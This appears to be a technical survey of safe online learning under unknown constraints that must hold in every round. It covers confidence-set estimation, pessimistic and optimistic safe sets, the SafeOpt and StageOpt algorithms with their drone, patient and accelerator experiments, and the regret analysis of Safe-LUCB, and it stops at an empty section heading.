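# Online Learning Under an Unknown Constraint That Must Hold in Every Round

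## The problem, its terms and the basic estimate

Online learning is the study of repeated decisions in which each choice brings a loss and some information that bears on later choices. In the problem considered here, every choice must also satisfy a constraint that the learner does not fully know at the start. Researchers running a dose-finding trial, for example, must keep toxicity at a tolerable level while they are still learning how it depends on the dose. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, give the example of a power network, whose operator must keep line flows and voltages within bounds while the parameters of the lines remain uncertain. Trial and error would find the limit by crossing it, so algorithms for this problem approach it from the safe side, using noisy measurements at actions already known to be safe.

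### The protocol and the requirement

The learner acts in rounds numbered 1 to $T$, and $T$ is the horizon. In round $t$ it chooses an action $x_t$, a vector of $d$ numbers, from a known convex set $\mathcal{X}$, and suffers a loss $f_t(x_t)$. The actions that respect the constraint form the safe set

$$\mathcal{X}^s=\{x\in\mathcal{X}: Ax\le b\},$$

where the matrix $A$ has $m$ rows, one for each limit, and the vector $b$ holds the limits themselves. The learner knows $b$ but not $A$. After each action it receives noisy value feedback, $y_t=Ax_t+\varepsilon_t$, which is the value of each constraint at the action just played plus random noise. It receives no reading for any other action.

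The measure of performance is regret,

$$R_T=\max_{u\in\mathcal{X}^s}\ \sum_{t\le T}\big[f_t(x_t)-f_t(u)\big],$$

the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed safe action in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best safe action or falls below it. The comparison action $u$ ranges over the whole true safe set, including the parts the learner has not yet dared to enter, so caution costs regret.

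The safety requirement is per-round feasibility:

$$\Pr\left(x_t\in\mathcal{X}^s\ \text{for all } t\le T\right)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

for a failure probability $\delta$ fixed in advance, say 0.05. The words "for all" stand inside the probability, and this makes the requirement much stricter than a bound on each round taken alone. A learner whose actions were each safe with probability 0.999, independently, would get through 1,000 rounds without a violation only about 37 percent of the time.

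The limit applies to the true value $Ax_t$, not to the noisy reading $y_t$. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) state in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* that single readings may exceed the threshold as long as the mean does not. If the reading is a yes-or-no record of failure, per-round feasibility caps the probability of failure in every round but does not rule out failures. For example, a dose-finding trial can meet the requirement and still have patients who react badly.

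*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) also studies a guarantee in expectation, $\mathbb{E}[Ax_t]\le b$ for every $t$. This guarantee is different because a learner could satisfy it by staying far inside the limit on some runs and exceeding it on others.

A larger literature, which *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) traces to Mannor, Mahdavi and their co-authors, controls cumulative violation, the sum of constraint excesses over all rounds. These methods do not meet the requirement above, because the sum can stay small while the learner breaks the limit in individual rounds. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, gives the example of constraint values that alternate between −1 and +1, which add up to zero although the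 learner breaks the limit in every second round. Summing only the positive values stops safe rounds from cancelling unsafe ones, but the learner can still break the limit in some round even if this total never grows with $T$. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) makes this point about deadlines in communication systems.

### Two settings for the loss

Two research communities study this problem, with different assumptions about the loss and what the learner sees of it. In online convex optimization, the losses $f_t$ are arbitrary convex functions that may change in every round, and an adversary may choose them based on the learner's past actions. After each round the learner sees the whole function, or at least its gradient at the action played. In a linear bandit, a single unknown reward vector $\theta^*$ stays fixed across rounds, and the learner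 sees only a noisy reward for the action it chose, with mean $\langle\theta^*,x_t\rangle$. Regret in this setting is the shortfall in expected reward against the best safe action.

In the bandit setting, the loss function is fixed, but the learner must play actions to learn about it. In online convex optimization, the learner gets information about the loss whatever it plays, but the loss function changes between rounds. In both settings, the learner gets information about the constraint only from the action it plays, so an action that appears to have low loss may teach it little about the limit. The algorithms differ mainly in how they handle this conflict.

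The benchmark is regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. When the learner knows the safe set, projected gradient descent, which takes a step against the gradient and then moves to the nearest allowed point, achieves this rate for convex losses, and no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. For linear bandits, Zhang and colleagues give a lower bound of order $(d-1)\sqrt{T}$ that holds even when the constraints never bind. A safe algorithm with regret $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{T})$ therefore matches the best dependence on $T$ possible with a known constraint, up to the logarithmic factors omitted from the $\tilde{O}$ notation.

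### What the standard assumptions do

Most of the literature shares a short list of assumptions, and each has a definite job in the proofs.

Because the constraint is linear, a reading at one action gives information about others. With no structure at all, even a thousand readings at one dose would reveal nothing about the next dose up. With $Ax\le b$, each limit has only $d$ unknown numbers, though the learner must still vary its actions enough to estimate all of them. Chaudhary and Kalathil note that repeating one safe action cannot do this, since its constraint value need not depend on every entry of $A$. They assume $b$ is known to simplify the analysis, and Hutchinson and colleagues also take it as known.

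The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before it, and it is sub-Gaussian with constant $R$, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Averaging therefore reduces the error at a known rate. If the noise in one round depends on the noise in earlier rounds, the same number of readings gives a less precise estimate, so *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) uses a wider confidence set, with an extra term for the remaining dependence.

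The learner also knows the bounds $\|x\|\le L$ for every action, $\|a_i\|\le S$ for every row $a_i$ of $A$, and, for convex losses, $\|\nabla f_t\|\le G$. Playing an action at distance $r$ from the desired one therefore adds at most $Gr$ to that round's loss. Before any data arrive, the learner can use only $S$ to bound how steeply a constraint can rise, and $S$ also enters the width of every later confidence set. If a true row is longer than $S$, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

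The last part of the problem is a safe starting action, which the learner knows to be safe before round 1. Without one, the learner's first action might violate the constraint, and nothing it did later could undo the violation. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), who allow arbitrary action sets and constraint classes in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, call learning impossible without an initial set of safe actions. In the linear case one action is enough if it has slack, meaning that it satisfies the constraint with a positive margin. Suppose the learner knows a safe action $x^s$ and its constraint value $Ax^s$. It can then measure actions from $x^s$ and limits from $Ax^s$, which puts the safe action at the origin and turns the limits into margins, the smallest of which, $b_{\min}$, is the slack. Every action with $\|x\|\le b_{\min}/S$ is then safe, because $a_i^\top x\le S\|x\|\le b_{\min}$,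 so the learner can explore inside this ball from the first round. The less slack there is, the smaller the ball and the weaker the signal in the first measurements, and with no slack the ball is a single point where every measurement is pure noise.

Methods differ in how much they require one to know about the starting action. Chaudhary and Kalathil assume that its exact constraint value is known, reasoning that the action is usually already in use and there is plenty of data on it. Zhang and colleagues need only the action itself and use the readings to compute a lower bound on its slack. Their assumption is weaker, but someone must still establish that the action is safe.

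### The least-squares estimate and its radius

The learner estimates each row of $A$ by regularised least squares. After $t$ rounds it picks the vector $a$ that minimises $\sum_{s\le t}(y_{s,i}-a^\top x_s)^2+\lambda\|a\|^2$, where $\lambda>0$ is a small penalty. The solution is

$$\hat a_{i,t}=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s\,y_{s,i},\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_sx_s^\top .$$

The matrix $V_t$ is large in directions that the learner has played often and close to $\lambda$ in directions that it has avoided.

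For safety the learner needs to know how far the prediction $\hat a_{i,t}^\top x$ can lie from the true value $a_i^\top x$. Putting $y_{s,i}=a_i^\top x_s+\varepsilon_{s,i}$ into the formula gives

$$x^\top(\hat a_{i,t}-a_i)=x^\top V_t^{-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\varepsilon_{s,i}\,x_s-\lambda\,x^\top V_t^{-1}a_i .$$

One part comes from noise and the other from the penalty, which pulls the estimate toward zero. Write $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error by

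$$\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}\left(\Big\|\sum_{s=1}^{t}\varepsilon_{s,i}\,x_s\Big\|_{V_t^{-1}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S\right).$$

The remaining step is to bound the noise sum. Textbook regression theory does not apply because it treats the measurement points as fixed, whereas here each action depends on earlier readings and hence on earlier noise. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved what is now the standard bound that allows for this dependence. They report that several earlier authors had made mistakes by overlooking it.

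Their proof uses the fact that $\varepsilon_{s,i}$ has mean zero even given the action $x_s$, so the noise sum is a martingale, a process with no predictable drift. From it they build a non-negative quantity, exponential in the size of the sum, whose expectation never exceeds 1. Such a quantity is rarely large. They then look at the first round in which the bound fails, if there is one, and show that such a round exists with probability at most $\delta$. Looking at the first failure covers all rounds at once, with no need to divide $\delta$ among them. With $\delta/m$ for each of the $m$ rows, the result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t$, all $i$ and all $x$,

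$$\hat a_{i,t}^\top x-\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}\ \le\ a_i^\top x\ \le\ \hat a_{i,t}^\top x+\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$

where the confidence radius is

$$\beta_t=R\sqrt{2\log\frac{m\,\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\lambda^{d/2}}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

Papers on safe learning usually quote a simpler form, $R\sqrt{d\log\big((1+tL^2/\lambda)\,m/\delta\big)}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S$. It follows from the determinant form when $d$ is at least 2.

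The radius grows only like the square root of a logarithm, so changes in the margin of error come mostly from the factor $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. If the learner plays the same unit vector $x$ in $n$ rounds, this factor equals $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$, so halving the margin takes about four times as many rounds. The margin hardly changes in a direction that the learner has never tried.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues designed the bound for the reward vector of an ordinary linear bandit, where a wide confidence set slows learning. In their experiments, regret was about ten times lower than under an earlier, looser construction. When the learner must also respect a constraint, a wider set forces it to stay further from the limit.

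### The pessimistic and the optimistic set

The confidence set for row $i$ contains every vector $a$ with $\|a-\hat a_{i,t}\|_{V_t}\le\beta_t$. Geometrically it is an ellipsoid, long in directions with little data. Over this ellipsoid the largest possible value of $a^\top x$ is exactly $\hat a_{i,t}^\top x+\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ and the smallest is the same expression with a minus sign. A demand on infinitely many candidate rows thus reduces to one inequality for each limit. The pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe for every candidate in the confidence set,

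$$\mathcal{P}_t=\{x\in\mathcal{X}:\ \hat a_{i,t}^\top x+\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le b_i\ \text{for all } i\},$$

and the optimistic set contains those that are safe for at least one,

$$\mathcal{O}_t=\{x\in\mathcal{X}:\ \hat a_{i,t}^\top x-\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}\le b_i\ \text{for all } i\}.$$

Whenever the confidence sets contain the true rows, $\mathcal{P}_t\subseteq\mathcal{X}^s\subseteq\mathcal{O}_t$. Nearly every safety proof in the linear case relies on these inclusions. The confidence sets contain the true rows in all rounds simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$, so a learner that always plays from the current pessimistic set meets the requirement, however it chooses within that set. The pessimistic set is never empty, because the origin satisfies the pessimistic inequality for any data.

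The optimistic set is useful for regret because it contains the best safe action. An algorithm that searches there therefore does not rule out the action its regret is measured against. However, some members of the set are unsafe, and the minus sign in front of the norm means that $\mathcal{O}_t$ need not be convex, while $\mathcal{P}_t$ always is.

Sridharan and Yoo give the two definitions for any class of constraint functions, not only linear ones. They take the largest and smallest values over all functions that still fit the data, and the same inclusions hold with high probability. In the linear case, these values have an explicit formula.

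### An example with numbers

Let the action be a number $x$ between 0 and 2, with the constraint $ax\le 1$ for an unknown slope $a$. The true slope is 0.8, so the safe set runs from 0 to 1.25. The learner knows that the slope is at most 2 in absolute value ($S=2$), that the noise constant is $R=0.05$, and that $x=0$ is safe with slack 1. It sets $\lambda=0.0025$ and $\delta=0.05$.

Before the learner takes any readings, the bound on the slope guarantees that every action up to $1/2$ is safe. Playing 0 would be safe but uninformative, because the reading there does not depend on the slope. So the learner plays 0.5 four times and gets readings of 0.44, 0.35, 0.47 and 0.38, where the true value is 0.40. Then $V=0.0025+4\times0.25=1.0025$, the estimate of the slope is $0.82/1.0025\approx0.818$, and the radius is $\beta\approx0.273$. The confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.545 to 1.091.

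In one dimension the two sets are intervals that start at 0. The steepest slope still possible, 1.091, gives the pessimistic endpoint $1/1.091\approx0.917$, and the shallowest, 0.545, gives the optimistic endpoint $1/0.545\approx1.83$. The true endpoint, 1.25, lies between them. *Safety by Design* (2026), which treats bandits with a continuous action of this kind, also uses the pessimistic endpoint, choosing the parameter in the confidence set that makes the upper end of the safe interval smallest.

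A learner that used only the estimate would now play $1/0.818\approx1.22$, which happens to be safe. If the same four errors had had opposite signs, the estimate would have been 0.778 and the action 1.285, giving a true constraint value of 1.03, above the limit of 1. The pessimistic endpoint would have been about 0.95, still well within the limit.

Suppose that the loss is $-x$, so that larger actions are better. The best safe action is 1.25, and a learner that stopped updating and stayed at 0.917 would lose a third of a unit in every round. It needs more readings, and the actions at which it takes them matter. Four rounds at 0.9, with readings 0.75, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.77, raise $V$ to 4.24 and narrow the interval for the slope to between 0.671 and 0.946. The upper end of the pessimistic set rises to 1.06, and that of the optimistic set falls to 1.49. Four more rounds at 0.5 would have added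 more than twice as much regret and left an uncertainty of ±0.20 in the slope instead of ±0.14.

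## The first methods that enlarge a certified safe set, 2015–2018

Many real constraints are nonlinear. For example, a patient's response to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord may rise and fall as the stimulation changes. The first algorithms for nonlinear constraints start from a few actions known to be safe and gradually add others close to them, because the constraint's value cannot differ much between nearby actions.

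The best known of these algorithms is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The learner looks for the action that maximises an unknown function $f$ over a finite set $D$, and every action it plays must satisfy $f(x)\ge h$ for a fixed threshold $h$. So $f$ is both the reward and the constraint, and the limit is a lower bound instead of an upper bound. Schreiter et al. (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, presented a method that explores within a safe region without looking for a best action. They proved an upper bound on its probability of failure and tested it on holding up an inverted pendulum.

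### How SafeOpt works

The learner starts with a seed set $S_0$ of one or more safe actions. It also knows a Lipschitz constant $L$ that limits how steeply $f$ can change, so that $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,d(x,x')$ for a distance $d$ between actions.

To estimate $f$ it uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A kernel $k(x,x')$ sets how strongly the values at two actions go together, and with the usual kernels this link fades with distance. After readings $y$ at $t$ actions, the estimate and its variance are

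$$\mu_t(x)=k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k_t(x)^\top(K_t+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_t(x).$$

Here $K_t$ holds the kernel values between the measured actions, $k_t(x)$ holds those between $x$ and the measured actions, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With the kernel $k(x,x')=x^\top x'$, these formulas reduce to regularised least squares with $\lambda=\sigma^2$, and $\sigma_t(x)$ becomes $\sigma\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. The Gaussian process therefore plays the same role for nonlinear functions as the ellipsoid did for linear ones.

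Each round has four steps. The learner first computes the interval $\mu_{t-1}(x)\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ for every action and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that action, so that no interval widens. The resulting interval has lower end $\ell_t(x)$, upper end $u_t(x)$ and width $w_t(x)$.

Then it certifies new actions. An action $x'$ joins the safe set if some action $x$ already in it has

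$$\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h.$$

In words, $f$ stays above the threshold at $x'$ even if it takes its lowest plausible value at $x$ and falls as steeply as it can on the way to $x'$. An action $x$ with lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ therefore certifies every action within distance $(\ell_t(x)-h)/L$ of it. The same reasoning gave the ball of radius $b_{\min}/S$ around the safe starting action in the linear case.

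Next the learner identifies two kinds of certified action. Maximisers are those that might still be the best, meaning that $u_t(x)$ is at least the largest lower bound in the safe set. Expanders are those that might enlarge the safe set, meaning that at least one new action would pass the test above if $f(x)$ were equal to $u_t(x)$.

Finally, SafeOpt plays the maximiser or expander with the widest confidence interval, which early on is usually an action near the edge of the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a greedy variant that plays the certified action with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, with 100 seeds for each, the variant did worse on average because it sometimes neglected low-reward actions near the edge and got stuck at a local optimum.

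### What the theorem guarantees

The safety half of the proof uses the fact that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function lies inside all the intervals in all rounds. When it does, every certified action $x'$ satisfies $f(x')\ge f(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge\ell_t(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$, so the learner never plays an unsafe action. This guarantee is per-round feasibility, with the true function value in place of $Ax_t$.

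The other half needs a notion of what the learner could reach. Suppose that it can learn $f$ on a set $S$ only up to an error $\epsilon$. Then it can extend $S$ to

$$R_\epsilon(S)=S\cup\{x\in D:\ f(x')-\epsilon-L\,d(x,x')\ge h\ \text{for some } x'\in S\}.$$

Repeating this from the seed until nothing changes gives the reachable set $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all actions are safe and, from some round $t^*$ on, the certified action with the highest lower bound is within $\epsilon$ of the best action in $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$. The number $t^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

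$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}}\ \ge\ \frac{8\,\big(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\big)}{\epsilon^2\log(1+\sigma^{-2})},\qquad \beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ bounds the complexity of $f$ under the kernel and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ readings can give about it.

The proof for $t^*$ proceeds in stages. While the safe set does not change, the lists of maximisers and expanders can only shrink, and the widest interval among them narrows at a known rate. Once its width falls below $\epsilon$, either the safe set grows and a new stage begins, or the learner has already certified the whole reachable set. There can be no more stages than reachable actions, which explains the factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$.

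### A better region that the learner never finds

Let the actions be $0, 0.1, 0.2, \ldots, 10$, with threshold $h=0$. The true function is $f(x)=1-0.5\,|x-2|$ for $x\le 5$ and $f(x)=0.5\,(x-6)$ for $x>5$. The actions from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10 are safe, and those strictly between 4 and 6 are unsafe. The best action is 10, with a value of 2. The learner knows that the slope of $f$ is at most $L=1$ in absolute value, and its seed is the action 1, where $f=0.5$.

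Suppose the learner can learn values to within an error of 0.1. From the seed it can certify actions up to $1+0.5-0.1=1.4$. At 1.4 the value is 0.7, so it can then reach 2.0, followed by 2.9, 3.3, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. At 3.7 the value is only 0.15, which lets the learner go 0.05 further after subtracting the error. The next action is farther away than that, so the expansion stops. The best action it has found is 2, with a value of 1, which is half the value of action 10.

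To certify the action 6 from 3.7, the learner would need a value of 2.4 at 3.7. More data would not help, because certifying one action from another also certifies every action between them. A learner that certified 6 would therefore also have certified 5, which is unsafe.

A cleverer algorithm could not do better with the same knowledge. A second function with the same Lipschitz constant could agree with $f$ up to $x=5$ and then keep falling, to $-3$ at $x=10$. It would produce the same readings in the first safe region. A learner that tries 10 when the true function is $f$ would therefore also try it when the true function is the second one, and would then break the limit. Later work turned this kind of argument into a general impossibility theorem. Someone who knows of a safe action on the far side can add it to the seed set, and the learner then explores both regions. *GoSafe* (2021),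 a paper on robot learning, accordingly describes the guarantee as finding the optimum connected to the initial safe set.

The example also shows how loose the bound on $t^*$ is. It has 39 reachable actions when $\epsilon=0$. With a noise level of 0.05, a kernel of unit variance, $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is more than ten billion rounds. Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt for 100 rounds in their synthetic tests. The safety guarantee holds from the first round, but the near-optimality guarantee in effect shows only that the learner eventually becomes near-optimal.

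### StageOpt: expansion first, optimisation second

SafeOpt was designed for a single function. If it is generalised to separate safety functions $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and the learner plays the action with the widest confidence interval across all functions, its choice depends on the units in which each function is measured. The learner would be comparing uncertainty about, say, grip force with uncertainty about temperature, and rescaling either one could change which action it plays.

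*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which avoids the comparison by expanding the safe set first and optimising afterwards. The first stage plays only expanders, again choosing the one with the widest interval, until every expander's interval is narrower than $\epsilon$ or the $T_0$ rounds set aside for this stage run out. The second stage plays the certified action with the highest upper bound on the reward. One theorem shows that the first stage covers the reachable set after a bounded number of rounds, and another shows that the second stage then comes within a chosen tolerance of the best action in that set. Both guarantees depend on the seed, as SafeOpt's do, and Sui and colleagues note that the global optimum may lie in a separate safe region.

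Separating the stages lets a doctor ask a patient only whether a stimulus is comfortable during the first stage and assess its benefit later. However, because the expansion stage does not consider reward, the learner may use rounds to map parts of the safe region that could not contain a good action.

In simulations with 100 rounds, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good actions sooner. The safety functions in those tests varied a tenth as much as the reward, a kind of mismatch StageOpt was designed to handle.

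### Drones, a patient and particle accelerators

The experiments in the SafeOpt paper used recorded data. The spinal stimulation data came from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. In a test on film ratings, the safety threshold was the average rating, and SafeOpt still made rare unsafe recommendations.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran the algorithm on a physical machine for the first time. They tuned two gains of the controller that moves a small commercial drone, choosing among 10,000 combinations. In each experiment the drone had to shift its position by one metre, and they scored its flight over five seconds. None of the 30 experiments fell below the safety threshold, and the final controller was fast and smooth. They point out that an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun with gains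 that make the drone unstable. They also found that the learner needs slack here too, since the algorithm could certify nothing around the starting controller if the threshold equalled that controller's performance.

This run differed from the theorem in two ways. The researchers dropped the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to know for a real machine, and certified an action whenever its own lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ cleared the threshold. They also fixed the intervals at two standard deviations. In a longer paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig prove that dropping the constant keeps the safety guarantee if the intervals are wide enough, but they could no longer prove that the algorithm explores the whole reachable set. They concede that constant intervals roughly limit the chance of failure in each round, not over the whole run. Under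 the Gaussian model, the chance that a certified action is unsafe is at most about 2.3 percent, which over 30 rounds can add up to 68 percent in the worst case.

In the longer paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues also tuned a more aggressive controller, defining safety only by how closely the drone followed its target position. The algorithm moved toward settings that reacted very fast and amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped after the first serious crash. They then added a second constraint, a cap of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, and the algorithm stopped expanding the safe set before it violated either limit. With similar constraints, they tuned flights around a circle with a one-metre radius, safely raising the speed from 1 m/s to 1.8 m/s. The crash does not contradict the theorem, which covers only the limits that someone has specified and measured, and a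 limit on tracking error alone did not rule out the dangerous settings.

StageOpt chose stimulation patterns for a 32-channel electrode implant in a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), who did 564 gripping trials over 10 weeks. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues report that it sampled no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations, and after about 400 its patterns outperformed the physicians' best choice.

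This is encouraging but weak evidence that the guarantee holds. The guarantee covers entire runs, so one patient without a violation counts as a single observation, however many trials the run contains. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 percent per run, with 95 percent confidence, would take 59 runs in a row without a violation. The method also assumes that the patient's response stays the same throughout, although the therapy aims to improve it.

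SafeOpt checks a grid of actions, which Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) consider difficult with more than three parameters. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, they run SafeOpt along one line through the parameter space at a time, always through the best point so far. They used this method to tune up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which uses a particle accelerator to produce X-ray pulses, and report that it kept electron losses within the limits.

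A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022), extended the work to a proton accelerator, where a single loss monitor above its limit can shut down the beam. They tuned up to 16 parameters under as many as 224 constraints and limited the size of each step. Because the model predicts only the average loss at a setting, they also allow for a safety margin to keep single noisy readings below the limit. In one of their synthetic plots, a kernel tuned for too smooth a function leads to an unsafe query, an early sign of doubts about the Gaussian-process bounds.

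### Why these papers measure convergence and not regret

None of the 2015–2018 guarantees bounds the learner's total loss against the best safe action. One reason is that a doctor or engineer who tunes a device wants one good setting at the end, and the quality of the settings tried along the way matters little as long as they are safe. Sui and colleagues therefore compare their goal to best-arm identification, in which a learner tries to find the best option in as few trials as possible. The corresponding measure is simple regret, the shortfall of the final recommendation alone. An expander near the edge of the safe set may have a poor reward, which adds to cumulative regret but not to simple regret.

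The other reason is the gap. In the example above, a learner that settles on action 2 gives up one unit per round compared with action 10, so its regret against the best safe action grows in proportion to $T$. No safe algorithm could prevent this. A sublinear bound requires a weaker comparison, such as the best reachable action, or an assumption that the best action is reachable.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) takes the second route. The learner first plays random actions from a known safe set for a fixed number of rounds, enough for the certified set to include the best action with high probability. It then plays the certified action with the highest upper bound on the reward. The gap cannot arise with linear constraints because the safe set is convex, so a straight line of safe actions connects the safe starting action to the best one.

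## Linear bandits from T^{2/3} to √T, 2019–2024

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, proved what seems to be the first regret bound for a bandit that must respect an unknown limit in every round. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, handles linear constraints, and its regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ on some problems and like $T^{2/3}$ on others. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000. Within a year, researchers had algorithms that achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret on all problems, provided the learner also gets measurements of the constraint's value.

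### Safe-LUCB: explore first, then optimise

In the setting of Amani and colleagues, one unknown vector $\theta$ determines both the reward and the constraint. The learner receives a noisy reward with mean $\theta^\top x$ and must keep

$$\theta^\top Bx\le b$$

in every round. It knows the matrix $B$ and the limit $b>0$, but it gets no reading of the constraint's value and has to infer it from the rewards. A grid operator who sets electricity prices is in a similar position, since the customers' response to prices determines both the operator's costs and the load on the lines. The origin is the safe starting action, and its slack is $b$.

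For the first $T'$ rounds the learner plays random actions with $\|Bx\|\le b/S$. These are safe for every $\theta$ of length at most $S$, by the same argument that gave the ball around the safe starting action. Because random play produces data in every direction, after $T'$ rounds the smallest eigenvalue of $V_t$, which measures how well the learner knows its least explored direction, is at least $\lambda+\lambda_-T'/2$ with high probability. The constant $\lambda_->0$ depends on the set of random actions. The uncertainty about the constraint value of any action therefore falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{T'}$.

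In each later round, the learner computes the pessimistic set and plays the action in it with the highest upper confidence bound on the reward, $\hat\theta_t^\top x+\beta_t\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. This is the standard linear upper confidence bound (LUCB) rule for linear bandits, restricted to actions the learner can certify as safe.

To see what the restriction costs, let $U_t$ be the highest upper bound in the pessimistic set and $x^*$ the best safe action. The regret of one round is

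$$\theta^\top x^*-\theta^\top x_t=\big(U_t-\theta^\top x_t\big)+\big(\theta^\top x^*-U_t\big).$$

The term $U_t-\theta^\top x_t$ is at most $2\beta_t\|x_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, twice the uncertainty at the action just played. This bound shrinks as the learner plays similar actions, and its sum over all rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$, for the same reason that $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt T$ is about $2\sqrt T$. In an ordinary bandit, the term $\theta^\top x^*-U_t$ is never positive, because the learner could have chosen $x^*$, whose upper bound is at least its true reward. Under an unknown constraint, $x^*$ may lie outside the pessimistic set, which can make the term positive. Amani and colleagues call this term the regret of safety.

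### The gap between the best action and the boundary

How large the regret of safety becomes depends on the gap

$$\Delta=b-\theta^\top Bx^*,$$

the margin by which the best safe action satisfies the constraint. The slack is the same margin at the starting action. The pessimistic estimate of the constraint value at $x^*$ exceeds the true value by at most $2\beta_t\|Bx^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}$. Once this is smaller than $\Delta$, the pessimistic set contains $x^*$ and the regret of safety disappears. An exploration phase of

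$$T'=\frac{8L^2\|B\|^2\beta_T^2}{\lambda_-\Delta^2}$$

rounds is enough, unless the random sampling needs a little longer to cover all directions. Since $\beta_T^2$ grows only logarithmically with $T$, exploration adds little to the regret, and the total is $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$. Halving the gap makes the phase four times as long, and the learner has to know $\Delta$, or a lower bound on it, to set the length.

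Amani and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional problem with 100,000 rounds, in which 1,054 rounds of exploration were enough to certify the best action. A learner that skipped exploration had still not certified it after 50,000 rounds.

If the gap is zero, no amount of exploration is sure to certify $x^*$. The learner can only certify a shortened version $\alpha x^*$, with

$$1-\alpha\le\frac{2\beta_t\|Bx^*\|_{V_t^{-1}}}{b},$$

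which is of order $1/\sqrt{T'}$. The regret of safety is then up to about $T/\sqrt{T'}$ over the whole run, while the exploration phase itself costs about $T'$. Longer exploration lowers one cost and raises the other, and the sum is smallest, ignoring constants and logarithms, when $T'$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. With a million rounds, for example, the learner explores for 10,000 rounds and then loses about 0.01 in each later round, which adds up to another 10,000.

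When the set of allowed actions is convex, the gap is zero whenever the unknown constraint changes the best action. Suppose instead that the gap is positive, so the best safe action $x^*$ satisfies the constraint with room to spare. If some allowed action had a higher reward, the learner could move slightly from $x^*$ towards it, stay safe and do better, so $x^*$ would not be the best safe action. On convex sets, the $\sqrt T$ bound for Safe-LUCB therefore covers only problems where the constraint limits exploration but does not change the best action. With a finite list of actions, such as a few fixed doses, the gap can be positive even when the constraint rules out the most rewarding action. Amani and colleagues extend their result to finite lists, assuming that the gap is positive in every round.

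Amani and colleagues also propose a variant, GSLUCB, for learners that do not know the gap $\Delta$. The learner begins with the long exploration phase that a zero gap would require. In each round it computes the gap that each $\theta$ in the confidence set would imply and takes the smallest as a lower bound on $\Delta$. When this bound is positive, the learner stops exploring if it has already explored as much as a gap of that size requires. In the worst case it explores as long as Safe-LUCB does with a zero gap. In a simulation with 15 actions in four dimensions, averaged over 20 random problems, its regret came close to that of a learner that knew the gap. Amani and colleagues did not prove a separate regret bound for GSLUCB, and the lower bound on the gap is hard to compute unless the set of actions is finite. They also left open whether any algorithm can beat $T^{2/3}$ regret in their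 setting when the gap is zero.

### What readings of the constraint change

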